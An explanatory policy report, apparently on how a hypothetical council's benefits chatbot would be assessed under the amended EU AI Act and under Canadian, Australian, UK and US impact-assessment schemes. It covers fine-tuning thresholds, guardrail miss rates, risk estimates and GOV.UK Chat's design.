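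| Updates | The provider decides when to change or retire a version | The provider and the platform decide | The deployer decides |
| Testing | The whole system, with the supplier's filters always on | The whole system, under different filter settings | Each layer alone and all of them together |

The options differ most in the testing they allow. The council can switch off every layer to see what each one contributes, and can use probes, only if it downloads the weights. But it then needs staff who can run and secure a model, and nobody else will be monitoring for misuse.

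### What a deployer cannot know

No arrangement reveals the training data in full. According to the European Commission, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the training content and give organisations that build on the model information about the data's type, origin and selection. The council could not determine from this whether the model was trained on an old set of benefit rules or on the questions in a benchmark. Providers of free, open-source models may not have to give builders this information unless the model is powerful enough to pose what EU law calls systemic risk. A deployer that downloads the weights can therefore have the least documentation despite having the most control over the model.

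The supplier's filters are also hard to study from outside. When the system refuses a claimant's question, the council may not know whether the model or a filter caused the refusal, and so whether to reword its system prompt or complain to the supplier.

Suppliers can also change a system without the deployer doing anything. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a vendor that replaces the model inside a recruitment system with a newer one, which significantly affects the system's accuracy. Some companies first try an update on a random selection of users.

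The council could watch for such changes by sending the same 1,000 permitted messages through its system every week. If the system usually blocks about 20, the count would rarely exceed 29 by chance, so a week with 40 would suggest a change. A trial on only some of the messages would be much harder to notice. If 5% went to a new version that blocked 4% instead of 2%, the expected count would rise only from 20 to 21.

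Even an announced update to one system can make another system less reliable. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery and a second to raise alarms on the ward. The second sets its alarm threshold from the first system's score. An update makes the first more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarms may get worse because their maker tested them with the old scores. A guard classifier tuned to one model's answers may also get worse when that model is updated.

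Providers also know little about deployers. Schnurr points out that a company serving many customers through an interface may be unable to monitor everything those customers build.

### Model provider, system provider and deployer

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, assigns duties by role. The EU amended it in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. A marked-up copy of the law, Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the definitions now in force:

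- A model provider develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name.
- A system provider does the same with an AI system, or puts the system into service for its own use.
- A deployer, in the law's narrower sense, uses an AI system under its own authority.

The council in the running example seems to be British, and the Act would seldom apply to a British council that serves only local residents. Suppose instead that it is in an EU country. If it builds the benefits assistant on a third-party model and launches it under its own name, it is both the system provider and, because it uses the assistant, the deployer. If it buys a finished assistant from a software company, that company is the system provider and the council is only the deployer.

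The difference between providers and deployers matters most for high-risk systems. Providers must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, and must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against those requirements. Deployers have lighter duties. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. They must also keep the system logs they control for at least six months. With a rented system, the supplier may hold some of the logs.

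Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include recruitment, credit scoring and deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. An assistant that only explains the rules may fall outside the list, but telling a claimant "you no longer qualify" comes much closer to a listed use. A subject limit would support a lower-risk classification if it actually kept the assistant away from individual cases.

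A provider can also argue that a listed system only does preparatory work and poses no significant risk. The provider must then document its reasoning and register the system, and an authority that disagrees can require corrections.

### How a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system

An organisation that did not build a high-risk system can still take on all the duties of its provider. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the Commission's online copy of the amended text, lists three ways this can happen.

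The first is rebranding, which means putting one's own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market. If the council bought a system for assessing benefit claims and launched it as its own product, it would become the provider. The two parties can divide the duties differently by contract.

The second is a substantial modification to a system that remains high-risk. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment, and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose that the provider assessed. Schnurr describes a retailer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants. Its personnel department starts using the tool to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings. This would probably be a substantial modification. Lowering the cut-off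 for the shortlist through the vendor's settings menu would be a much less clear case.

The third is giving a system a new, high-risk purpose. In Schnurr's example, a company connects to a general chat system to build a tool that ranks CVs. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the purpose, even though it hasn't altered the chat system. Schnurr finds the law unclear when a company gives all its staff a general assistant and some people in personnel use it to compare candidates. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers of high-risk systems.

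Guardrails can raise the same question. Schnurr suggests that official guidance should list the kinds of change that may alter a system's risk, including new filter settings, replacement guardrails and different safety thresholds. This is difficult for careful deployers because a guard classifier often needs a new threshold after the model changes. It is sensible to plan for this in the original assessment, which could set the range within which the threshold may move, the tests required before it moves, and the limits on misses and false blocks. A deployer that buys a finished system would need the vendor to include this.

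A provider has a reason to write a broad plan, because it need not reassess any change that it foresees. Schnurr wants routine updates to stay outside the rules for substantial modifications, but suggests that regulators might periodically check whether many small updates have added up to a large one. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared. Light treatment of updates would suit these companies, though the periodic check would suit them less.

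### Fine-tuning and the one-third guideline

A deployer that fine-tunes a model may become a model provider. The European Commission's guidelines set the threshold for fine-tuning at one third of the compute (the number of arithmetic operations) used to train the original model. The Commission does not normally treat a deployer that uses less as the model's provider.

A common estimate of training compute is

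C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens processed in training. Suppose the council tunes a model with 8 billion weights that its provider trained on 15 trillion tokens. The original training took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the line is at 2.4 × 10²³. The council's 2,000 past enquiries, at 500 tokens each and repeated for three epochs, come to 3 million tokens and about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. That is less than a millionth of the threshold.

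Deployers often cannot find out how much compute the original training took. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that a deployer that cannot even estimate it should use a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. Even the lower figure is more than 200,000 times the compute used in the council's run.

The Commission chose a high threshold so that most organisations could adapt models without taking on a model provider's duties. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that organisations above the threshold have those duties only for their modification. For example, they would add details of new data sources to the original documentation. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

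The threshold is a poor guide to safety because even a short fine-tuning run on a laptop can weaken a model's refusals. It is officially meant to identify significant changes in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, but a model can lose many of its refusals without an obvious change in any of these.

Lowering the threshold would do little to solve this. For models without systemic risk, a provider's duties mainly concern documentation and copyright, so lowering it would add paperwork without requiring anyone to test refusals. The rules for high-risk systems are more useful, because fine-tuning that affects compliance can count as a substantial modification however little compute it uses. But they do not help with systems outside the high-risk list, and the council's assistant may be one of these.

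### Duties for model developers or for those who modify models

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) considers how governments could close this kind of gap. It calls the organisation that builds a model the upstream developer. A downstream developer is anyone who modifies that model by fine-tuning it or adding scaffolding, which is software that extends what the model can do. The paper's proposals do not cover organisations that use a model unchanged.

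Governments could regulate downstream developers directly, by requiring them to test modified models for dangerous new capabilities and to report risks and incidents. The case for this is that the organisation making a change knows what it changed and why, whereas the original developer cannot predict every modification. It would also let a regulator step in when the original developer's precautions fail. But downstream developers are numerous and varied, many are small, and some lack the access or information needed to find the risks. Williams and colleagues therefore want any duties to cover only developers likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level.

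Alternatively, governments could require upstream developers to add safeguards and restrict certain modifications. There are far fewer of these companies, and they generally have the money and expertise to act. But they might forbid useful changes as well as dangerous ones, and a regulator would have little recourse if their measures did not work.

Governments could also issue voluntary guidance and clarify how the law on compensation for harm applies to downstream developers, without new regulation. This would burden the fewest organisations but might not reduce the risk enough.

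Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for upstream and downstream developers, and including modification risks in any regulation of upstream developers. Governments would impose direct duties on downstream developers only where those developers could still raise risk too far.

How well each approach works depends on how deployers obtain the model. A provider that offers fine-tuning through its interface can screen the examples and test the result. Once a deployer has downloaded the weights, the provider has little practical control over what the deployer does with them, so duties on the deployer matter more. The paper mainly addresses severe harms such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and intimate image abuse, so a council whose assistant had become slightly less cautious would probably fall under the voluntary guidance.

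### When missing safeguards make a system illegal

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act, as amended by the Digital Omnibus, has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if it supplies a system for that purpose. It also breaks the ban if its system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical modification, and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse.

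The preamble to the law lists safeguards such as refusal training, guardrails on prompts, content filters and usage restrictions. Under the preamble, they are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A provider would struggle to demonstrate that without measuring how often its filter misses such material, including when users try to get round it.

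A company that builds an image editor on a third-party model and sells it under its own name is the provider of that editor. If the model's own refusals are weak, the company has to make up for them. An organisation that only uses someone else's editor breaks the ban only if it makes the prohibited material with that editor, and it does not have to answer for safeguards the provider left out.

### Who owes a fundamental rights impact assessment

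Article 27 of the Act requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system may affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty depends on both the deployer and the use:

| Deployer and use | Assessment required? |
|---|---|
| Public body using a system listed in Annex III | Yes, except for critical infrastructure |
| Private company providing a public service with a system listed in Annex III | Yes, with the same exception |
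| Any organisation scoring people's credit, or assessing risk and setting prices for life or health insurance | Yes |
| Private retailer ranking job applicants | No, although the system is high-risk |
| Organisation using a system that is not high-risk | No |

The deployer must carry out the assessment even if another company built every layer. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider, but it must update anything that has changed. It must also send the results to the national authority that supervises AI systems. If the council both built and uses a system that decides benefit claims, it must carry out this assessment as deployer in addition to meeting its duties as provider.

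The Digital Omnibus did not change who must carry out an assessment, but it made the task somewhat simpler. The assessment can now refer to or include the relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law already requires for much risky processing. The EU's AI Office must supply a questionnaire that allows for this.

It also delayed the rules for Annex III systems, including the Article 27 duty, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in service by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A council that launched its system in 2027 could therefore have until 2030 to comply, unless it changed the design significantly before then. Replacing the underlying model might well count as such a change.

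Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the new amendments to the Act "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels mainly gave itself more time. This describes Article 27 fairly, since the delay there matters more than the simpler form. It fits Article 25 less well, because the amendments specify what help the original provider must give and allow fines for withholding it. However, Raposo's complaint is that the Act demands too much, and the Article 25 amendments do not reduce its demands.

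Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, argues that Article 27 sets a minimum, so national authorities may examine a system more rigorously than it requires before they use it. If so, the council's national government could require stricter checks without waiting for the EU to change the law.

### What contracts and usage policies add

A council that becomes the provider of a high-risk system needs information that only its suppliers have. Under Article 25, the original provider is no longer responsible for a version of the system that someone else has rebranded, modified or repurposed, but it must cooperate with the new provider. Under the amended text, this cooperation includes, where relevant, technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

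The original provider can avoid the duty to help by stating clearly that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. If the council changed the system anyway, it would have all the duties of a provider and no right to that help, and it might also be in breach of contract.

Another paragraph of Article 25 may still help. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models, tools and components to agree in writing on the information, access and assistance the provider needs to comply. This would cover both the company that rents the council a filter and the one that supplies the model. The paragraph makes no exception for suppliers that prohibit high-risk use, and Schnurr finds it unclear how the two provisions fit together.

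Free, open-source tools are exempt from the written agreement, but general-purpose models are not, even if anyone can download them. It is hard to see how the requirement would work for a council that downloads a model without dealing with its maker. The licence might have to serve as the agreement, though a standard licence is unlikely to oblige the maker to give any assistance.

Deployers also have duties to model providers under the providers' acceptable-use policies, which providers must include in the documentation they give to builders. These policies typically list forbidden uses and prohibit attempts to defeat the provider's safeguards. Read literally, that prohibition could cover the council's own adversarial tests, so the council should get written permission before running them.

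Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that it is not always clear who bears the legal duties after fine-tuning, and outlines how providers and licensees can address this in their contracts. Article 25 expressly allows the parties to reallocate duties after rebranding, but has no such wording for substantial modifications or new purposes. In those cases, a contract could make the supplier pay for some of the work, but the council would probably remain the provider in law.

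Contracts matter most for unannounced changes. Schnurr finds that the Act contains little on how organisations should tell one another about modifications, and sees no direct duty on someone who modifies a system to notify its original provider. The council should therefore ask for notice before any change to the model or its filters, and for continued access to the old version during the notice period. That period has to be long enough for the council to rerun its tests in every language it serves and reset its thresholds.

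## How guardrails enter an impact assessment

An impact assessment should turn test results, such as a filter's miss rate, into an estimate of how many people a system may harm and how badly. To do that, the council has to record which model it tested, which safeguards were running, and what happened to people whose messages the system blocked. ISO/IEC 42005, the international standard for these assessments, gives an order for recording this information. The law firm CMS notes in its summary that organisations can follow the standard without certification.

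### What to record under each heading

The documentation part of the ISO/IEC standard begins with the scope of the assessment. It then covers the system, its data, its models, where it will run and the people it affects, and ends with the impacts and the measures that address them. None of the headings mentions fine-tuning or guardrails, so the council has to decide where each fact belongs. This arrangement would work:

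| Heading | About fine-tuning | About guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| System information | Why the council tuned the model, and for what task | Every check on a message, in order, and what the user sees after a block |
| Data information and quality | Source, date and languages of the examples, and whether they include refusals | Source of the test messages, who labelled them, and what text each guard stores |
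| Algorithm and model information | Exact version before tuning, training settings, and harmful-compliance rates before and after | Name, version, policy and threshold of each guard |
| Deployment environment | Languages in which the council tested the tuned model | Languages in which each guard works, and what the system does if a guard goes offline |
| Relevant interested parties | People whose past enquiries became training examples | People whom a miss or false block would affect, including relatives who never use the assistant |
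| Impacts, failures and misuse | Harmful or wrong answers that the tuned model gives | Misses, false blocks and the other harms that guardrails cause |
| Measures | Any repair to the model, with test results from after the repair | The harm that each guard addresses, its measured error rates and its owner |

A guard classifier is itself an AI system, often from a different supplier, so the council has to decide whether to assess it separately from the assistant. The final draft of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025) allows an organisation to assess either a whole system or one component. It also recommends considering a single assessment where several AI systems are connected. The council should choose the single assessment, because if it assessed the two separately, it might test the filter on another model's answers and then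 assume in the assistant's assessment that the filter worked.

Under system information, the council separates intended uses, such as explaining benefit rules, from unintended ones, such as deciding a claim. It should also record any subject limit and how the system enforces it, because a limit such as "housing questions only" provides little assurance if it is just a line in the system prompt.

If the provider has not disclosed something about the model, the council should write "unknown" and note whom it asked and when, because a blank could mean that nobody looked.

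The heading on misuse covers more than attacks. The draft defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the developer or provider did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable behaviour" by intended users. A note adds that this includes the behaviour of children, elderly people and people with disabilities. A claimant might ask about her sister's claim, paste in a hospital letter, or treat a general explanation as a decision on her case, all without trying to defeat a safeguard. The council should test how each guardrail handles her message.

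The entries under measures are the most likely to be too vague. A reviewer can't tell from "Content filter enabled" whether the filter works. A more useful entry would be: "In October, the output check, version 3 at a threshold of 0.7, missed 16 of 54 harmful answers from the tuned model. The head of benefits reviews the result every quarter."

### Estimating the risk twice

The council can use figures like these to estimate risk before and after its safeguards. Suppose that N forbidden requests reach the model each month, that the model gives a harmful answer to a share h of them, and that the output check misses a share m of those answers. Then

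inherent risk = N × h

residual risk = N × h × m

Both results are counts of harmful answers a month. They don't yet take account of how serious each answer is.

Imagine 1,000 forbidden requests a month, a model that answers 5% of them harmfully as supplied, and an output check that misses 10% of harmful answers according to its maker. The council then fine-tunes the model on its past enquiries. When it tests the tuned model, the share of harmful answers has risen to 18%, and the check misses 30% of them. The estimate depends on which of these figures the council uses:

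| Figures used | Harmful answers before the check | Share that the check misses | Harmful answers that reach users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, maker's miss rate | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| Tuned model, maker's miss rate | 180 | 10% | 18 |
| Tuned model, miss rate on its own answers | 180 | 30% | 54 |

A council that relied on its suppliers' figures would report 5 harmful answers a month when the true number was 54. This could happen even if both suppliers were honest, because the provider tested a model that no claimant will use, and the filter's maker tested the filter on answers that this model did not write.

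The inherent estimate therefore has to use the model as fine-tuned, because fine-tuning is part of building the service and every answer that the guardrails receive comes from the tuned weights. In schemes where a low inherent rating ends the assessment early, using the provider's lower figure could also let the council stop before it had tested the guardrails. The estimate still has to use the fine-tuned model if the council mixed refusals into its training examples. The council can't switch those refusals off separately, so their effect is already in h.

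The council also has to decide which other parts of the system to include in the inherent estimate. Retrieval should be on, because relevant documents can make a model's answers more harmful. The council's own filters should be off, but a provider's filter that the council can't turn off has to be included, since the council can't observe the system without it. The council's system prompt is harder to classify, because the same text may describe the task and forbid certain answers. The council could test the prompt with and without the prohibitions, and count only the difference in results as the effect of a safeguard.

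### From a test to a monthly estimate

Suppose the council turns off its own output check and sends the tuned model 300 forbidden requests. The model gives 54 harmful answers, and when the council runs the check on them, it misses 16. Those 16 are 5.3% of the requests, which would mean about 53 undetected harmful answers a month. For a test of this size, the 95% interval is about 33 to 85. The assessment should include that range, because an approving officer might accept 33 but not 85.

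A filter is harder to test when the model is safer, because the model produces fewer harmful answers to test it on. At a harmful-answer rate of 5%, the same 300 requests would produce about 15 harmful answers, and a filter with a miss rate of 10% would miss only one or two. The council would need about 2,000 requests to collect 100 harmful answers. It could use harmful answers from another model, but it would then have to guess how well the filter catches those from its own model. If there is also an input filter, the council should send the requests through the complete system, because layers often miss the same messages.

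Forbidden requests may be a small part of the risk. In the earlier example, 200 of every 10,000 ordinary questions to the assistant drew a wrong statement about entitlement, and an output check stopped 150 of these statements. If the same check also withholds 2% of the 9,800 correct answers, users lose 196 correct answers. The estimate of inherent risk includes none of these losses, because they occur only when the check is running. To estimate residual risk, the council therefore has to add the harms its safeguards create to what remains of the inherent risk.

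The two numbers can't simply cancel out. A wrong answer might lead a family to lose months of rent support, while a withheld answer might mean someone has to make a phone call, or might leave a person who cannot phone with no help. CMS's summary of the standard recommends evaluating the magnitude and likelihood of each impact. The council could list wrong answers, withheld answers and harmful answers separately, with the severity of each and figures for the groups most affected.

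### Canada's fixed deduction

Governments differ in how much credit they give for safeguards, and in whether anyone has to show that the safeguards work. Canada has an explicit formula. Federal departments that automate administrative decisions must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The rule in force in May 2026 was

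current score = raw risk score, if the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum

current score = 0.85 × raw risk score, if the mitigation score is 80% or more

The current score, as a percentage, places the system in one of four impact levels, from Level I (little or no impact) to Level IV (very high impact). Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as more demanding peer review and more human involvement in decisions.

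Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, a department needs at least 62 mitigation points to get the deduction, and it gets none of it with fewer. The deduction changes the level only for systems just above a boundary. A raw score of 48 is 28% of the maximum, which is Level II, and the deduction reduces it to 40.8, or 24%, which is Level I. A raw score of 60 stays in Level II even after the deduction.

Some systems get no deduction but score low enough that one would hardly matter. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage a claims workload lists a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The current score stayed at 30, which put the system in Level I, with no requirement for peer review or notice.

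The mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. Departments get credit for having measures such as audit trails, a way to appeal and a completed privacy assessment. None of these categories covers a filter's miss rate. Two departments that gave the same answers would get the same 15% reduction, even if one's output check missed 18 harmful answers a month and the other's missed 54.

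The fixed deduction has some advantages. Anyone can check the arithmetic, departments have to publish the results, and no amount of mitigation can bring a system down from Level IV to Level I. A deduction that depended on measured error rates would need agreed tests, and departments might choose easy ones. The rule may change again. The World Privacy Forum (2024) reported that the scoring method had already changed, and that the Canadian team in charge called the tool a work in progress.

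The instruction for unknown answers is a bigger problem for third-party models. Departments that do not know an answer select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious on mitigation questions, where it gives no credit, but it makes the system look safer on risk questions. A department that could not find out how a provider's model worked might therefore get a lower risk score than one that found out and had to report a problem. Australian officials instead choose the higher rating when they are uncertain, which is a much better approach for deployers with opaque suppliers.

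### Explanations, scores and signatures

Australian officials explain the effect of their safeguards in words instead of applying a formula. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Human-centred values*, a web page that also covers the last steps of the assessment, they list each risk they rated medium or high before safeguards, summarise the controls, and explain how these changed the rating. They can include a filter's measured miss rate, but they could also write only that the filter "reduces the risk to low".

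The Australian scheme handles false blocks well because one of its risk categories is harm to the accessibility of government services. Considerable access problems for a modest number of people count as a moderate consequence. Extensive problems that disproportionately affect vulnerable groups count as a major one. The council could use this category to rate a filter that blocks twice as many messages in Polish, even if it stops almost every harmful answer.

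British officials can use numbers more directly. In the UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), teams score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. Each likelihood score has a probability band, from "rare" (below 5%) to "almost certain" (above 80%). Teams can estimate likelihood by testing a model's precision and recall, among other methods, and then choose treatments that bring the risk within limits the organisation has set.

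The bands give very different results depending on whether the team rates the risk per month or per forbidden request. With 5 harmful answers expected each month, the chance of at least one is over 99%, so the risk is "almost certain". With 54 expected, the rating is the same, although the problem is eleven times larger. Per forbidden request, the probabilities are 0.5% and 5.4%, which are "rare" and "unlikely". The council should therefore write the expected number of harmful answers beside the score.

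It is similarly unclear whether the impact bands apply to each loss or to the total. A cost to citizens of less than £1,000 is "negligible", while a cost between £20,000 and £100,000 is "major". If 50 households each lost £900 of rent support, an assessor who looked at each household separately would call the impact negligible, but one who added up the losses would get £45,000 and call it major.

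Some of the toolkit's treatments protect the organisation more than the public. One suggestion for poor accuracy is to tell users that they must verify the system's outputs and rely on them at their own risk. The toolkit classifies this as transferring the risk. The disclaimer might reduce the council's liability, but it doesn't help a claimant who loses housing support after a wrong answer. Assessors should not lower the residual risk rating because of a disclaimer unless tests show that it leads people to check the answers.

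The toolkit also lists completing a data protection impact assessment as a treatment for bias and unfairness. An assessment can lead to better safeguards, but completing the form does not reduce harm by itself. The assessment is mainly useful here for examining the personal data that the assistant and its guardrails handle, such as blocked messages in a supplier's logs. It could easily miss a wrong answer about housing rates, which might involve no personal data. CMS describes how organisations can reuse material between privacy and AI assessments, so the council could describe its data flows once and use the description in both.

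In the United States, federal agencies must complete an impact assessment before they deploy AI for a high-impact use. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on, for example, someone's rights, safety or access to public services. Government-wide rules from April 2025 also require pre-deployment tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes. An agency that cannot inspect a vendor's model can query the service and observe its outputs, or give the vendor test data and get the results. The assessment describes the likely impacts and any planned mitigation. A reviewer from the agency who did not help develop the system then examines the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk.

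These duties depend on how agencies classify each use of AI. The government's personnel agency advised in August 2026 that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). An agency might then use such a tool with a weak filter and never do the assessment required for high-impact uses.

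The schemes compare as follows:

| Scheme | How safeguards count | Whether a measured effect matters |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | A fixed 15% off the risk score if mitigation answers score at least 80% | Not in the formula |
| Australia | Officials explain how controls changed each medium or high rating | Officials can cite it in the explanation |
| United Kingdom | Teams choose treatments to bring a risk within agreed limits | Teams can use it to estimate likelihood |
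| United States, high-impact uses | The assessment describes mitigation, and an official accepts the risk | Agencies must test before deployment |

The best parts of these schemes would combine well for the council. It could use the British probabilities with a count beside them, the Australian category for lost access, and the American reviewer and signature. It could also publish the result, as Canada does, and give a safeguard credit only for the reduction in harm that its tests found.

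### Whether to rate a system before or after its safeguards

People who agree on all the test results can still disagree about whether the risk rating before or after safeguards should determine how much scrutiny a system gets. Using the rating before safeguards means that a dangerous use always gets a thorough review, while using the rating after safeguards means that a well-protected system can avoid some of the paperwork.

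The main argument for rating risk before safeguards is that safeguards can fail. Suppose two services each let through 5 harmful answers a month. One uses a model that gives 50 harmful answers and a filter that catches 45 of them. The other uses a model that gives 5 and has no filter. Their residual risk is the same, but if the filter stops working for a month, the first service lets through 50 harmful answers and the second still lets through 5. A rating based only on residual risk would not show this difference.

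Deployers also have a reason to overestimate their safeguards if doing so spares them a review. A review might reveal that a filter claimed to miss 10% of harmful answers actually misses 30%, so skipping it on the strength of the claimed figure would remove the best chance of correcting that figure. Even an accurate figure can become outdated, and the British toolkit warns that treatments may need to change as they become less effective.

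However, people use the system with its safeguards in place, so a rating that ignores them describes a service that may never exist. If the council gets no credit for a careful design, it has less reason to pay for one. Reviewers might also spend their limited time on a well-protected assistant while a poorly protected one waits. A rating without safeguards can also be somewhat arbitrary, since two assessors might disagree about whether the system prompt is a safeguard or part of the product.

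Existing schemes mostly base scrutiny on the risk rating a use receives before guardrails are counted. In Australia, a governance body must oversee any use with a high inherent rating, whatever its residual rating. In the United States, a use can count as high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. Canada makes a limited exception. Measures that a department reports in the questionnaire can lower its score by 15%, but carrying out the measures that its impact level requires does not lower the level. Otherwise a department could comply with the rules for Level III and then claim that they no longer applied.

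There is a strong case for using both ratings. The inherent rating should determine who reviews the system and how closely, because the review must still be adequate if a safeguard fails. Whether the system can launch should depend on the measured residual risk, which is the better estimate of what will happen to people. Publishing both would also show outsiders how much the service depends on its guardrails.

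Assessors still have to decide which design choices count as safeguards. One test is whether the harm would return if a component failed or someone changed a setting. If the council's assistant has no payment tool, no filter failure could make it pay anyone, so the inherent rating can reflect the tool's absence. If it has a payment tool and a classifier that blocks suspicious payments, the inherent rating should assume the classifier is off. An exact spending cap is more reliable than a classifier, but someone could still raise the cap or make a mistake in its code, so it also counts as a safeguard.

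A high rating protects people only if the duties that follow from it are hard to avoid. The US Department of Homeland Security's AI directive, updated in 2026, lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in it, including bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, objected in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He pointed out that the officer can grant waivers without independent review from the privacy or civil rights offices, and that the waivers have no expiry date.

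The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy. That policy allows agencies to waive minimum safeguards for high-impact uses, but only with a written risk assessment of the particular system, a yearly renewal and a public summary. Those conditions should still apply to the department's high-impact systems. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, doubts that the consistency requirement will restrain the officer much, because it should be easy to write a justification that explains away any conflict.

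### Changes that reopen an assessment

An assessment describes one version of a system, used by certain people for a certain purpose. The ISO/IEC draft recommends considering a new assessment after changes in the system's intended use, users, data, performance or surroundings, and completing it before making the change. For the assistant, six kinds of change should reopen the assessment:

| Change | What may no longer be true | What to do before making the change |
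|---|---|---|
| New model version or further fine-tuning | The share of harmful answers, and the guards' error rates | Repeat both risk estimates and reset the thresholds |
| New data, such as another document collection | The accuracy of answers, and who can see what | Test questions on the new material and check permissions |
| New threshold or guard policy | The balance between misses and false blocks | Rerun permitted and forbidden messages |
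| New language | Nearly every measured rate | Test the model and each guard in that language |
| New tool | The list of harms that the system can cause | Make a new inherent estimate and test the action gate |
| New user group | The number and type of requests, and the severity of errors | Consult the group and test messages like theirs |

Changing the threshold of an output check changes who gets harmed, so whoever approved the original balance between missed harmful answers and withheld correct answers should also approve the new balance. Suppose the council lowers its threshold and the miss rate falls from 30% to 20%. The number of harmful answers that get through falls from 54 to 36 a month. If the share of correct answers withheld rises from 2% to 4%, the number withheld rises from 196 to 392 for every 10,000 questions.

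A new user group can raise the risk even if the software stays the same. If the council opened the assistant to a neighbouring district and forbidden requests doubled to 2,000 a month, harmful answers would double from 54 to 108. If it opened the assistant to teenagers leaving care, the number of requests might barely change, but a wrong answer about housing could do much more damage. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) tells officials to revise their assessment answers when data sources, functions or user groups change, and provides a log for recording each review.

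Some changes come without warning, so the council can't always finish the assessment before they take effect. If its weekly test messages suggest that the provider has updated the model, the council should repeat the risk estimates straight away. It should decide in advance what to do until the new results arrive, such as sending questions about eviction to staff.

The council can reopen the assessment without starting again. The draft standard allows a shorter assessment to decide whether a system needs a full one, and the council could use the same approach for changes. When officers replace last year's housing rates with this year's, they could check a sample of answers and record the result. Adding immigration guidance would need a fuller review, because it brings new questions, new harms and people who may be afraid to contact the council directly.

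Regular reviews are still necessary because small changes may go unnoticed. Canadian departments must review their assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's function or scope changes. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that handle high volumes, affect many people, operate in fast-changing conditions or fall in the top two impact levels.

A system reused for another purpose needs a separate assessment, even if its model and guardrails stay the same. The new Homeland Security directive instructs the department to share its models and code across government. FedScoop reports that Bowman is concerned that one part of the department will adopt a model that another part reviewed for a different mission, even though the privacy and civil rights analysis for the new use might be entirely different. The council would face the same problem if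 its fraud team used the benefits assistant to look for suspicious claims. The filter might still miss 30% of harmful answers, but nobody would have measured how often the assistant wrongly flagged claimants as suspicious.

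## Deployed systems, their records and their failures

The British government runs a real service much like the hypothetical council assistant. GOV.UK Chat answers questions about tax, benefits, driving and other public services. The Government Digital Service (GDS), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built it on Anthropic's Claude. GDS did not fine-tune the model, so it contributed almost entirely through the documents, prompts and checks around it, about which it has published a good deal. Outside groups have tested the service since it opened to the public in 2026, and it answered some of their ordinary questions wrongly or not at all.

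### From question to answer

GDS sets the first limit by choosing which documents the system can search. GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages. According to DSIT, software removes types of document that are likely to contain personal data or are poorly suited to a chatbot, which leaves about 100,000 pages. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) notes that the system does not draw on the detailed tax manuals that HMRC, the tax authority, publishes.

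The pattern check for personal data runs before the system stores anything, so a question that fails never enters the database. GDS keeps the other questions on its servers for 12 months, even if users clear the conversation from their phones, according to DSIT's privacy notice for the service. Another check uses a language model to detect jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick the system into producing something its safeguards forbid.

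The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a router, a language model that picks a strategy for each reply. There are separate strategies for greetings, requests for advice and questions that GOV.UK guidance can answer. For the last group, the system searches for passages close in meaning to the question and favours the more current and relevant types of document. Claude then writes an answer, with instructions to use only those passages and to cite them. If the passages cover only part of the question, Claude gives a partial answer.

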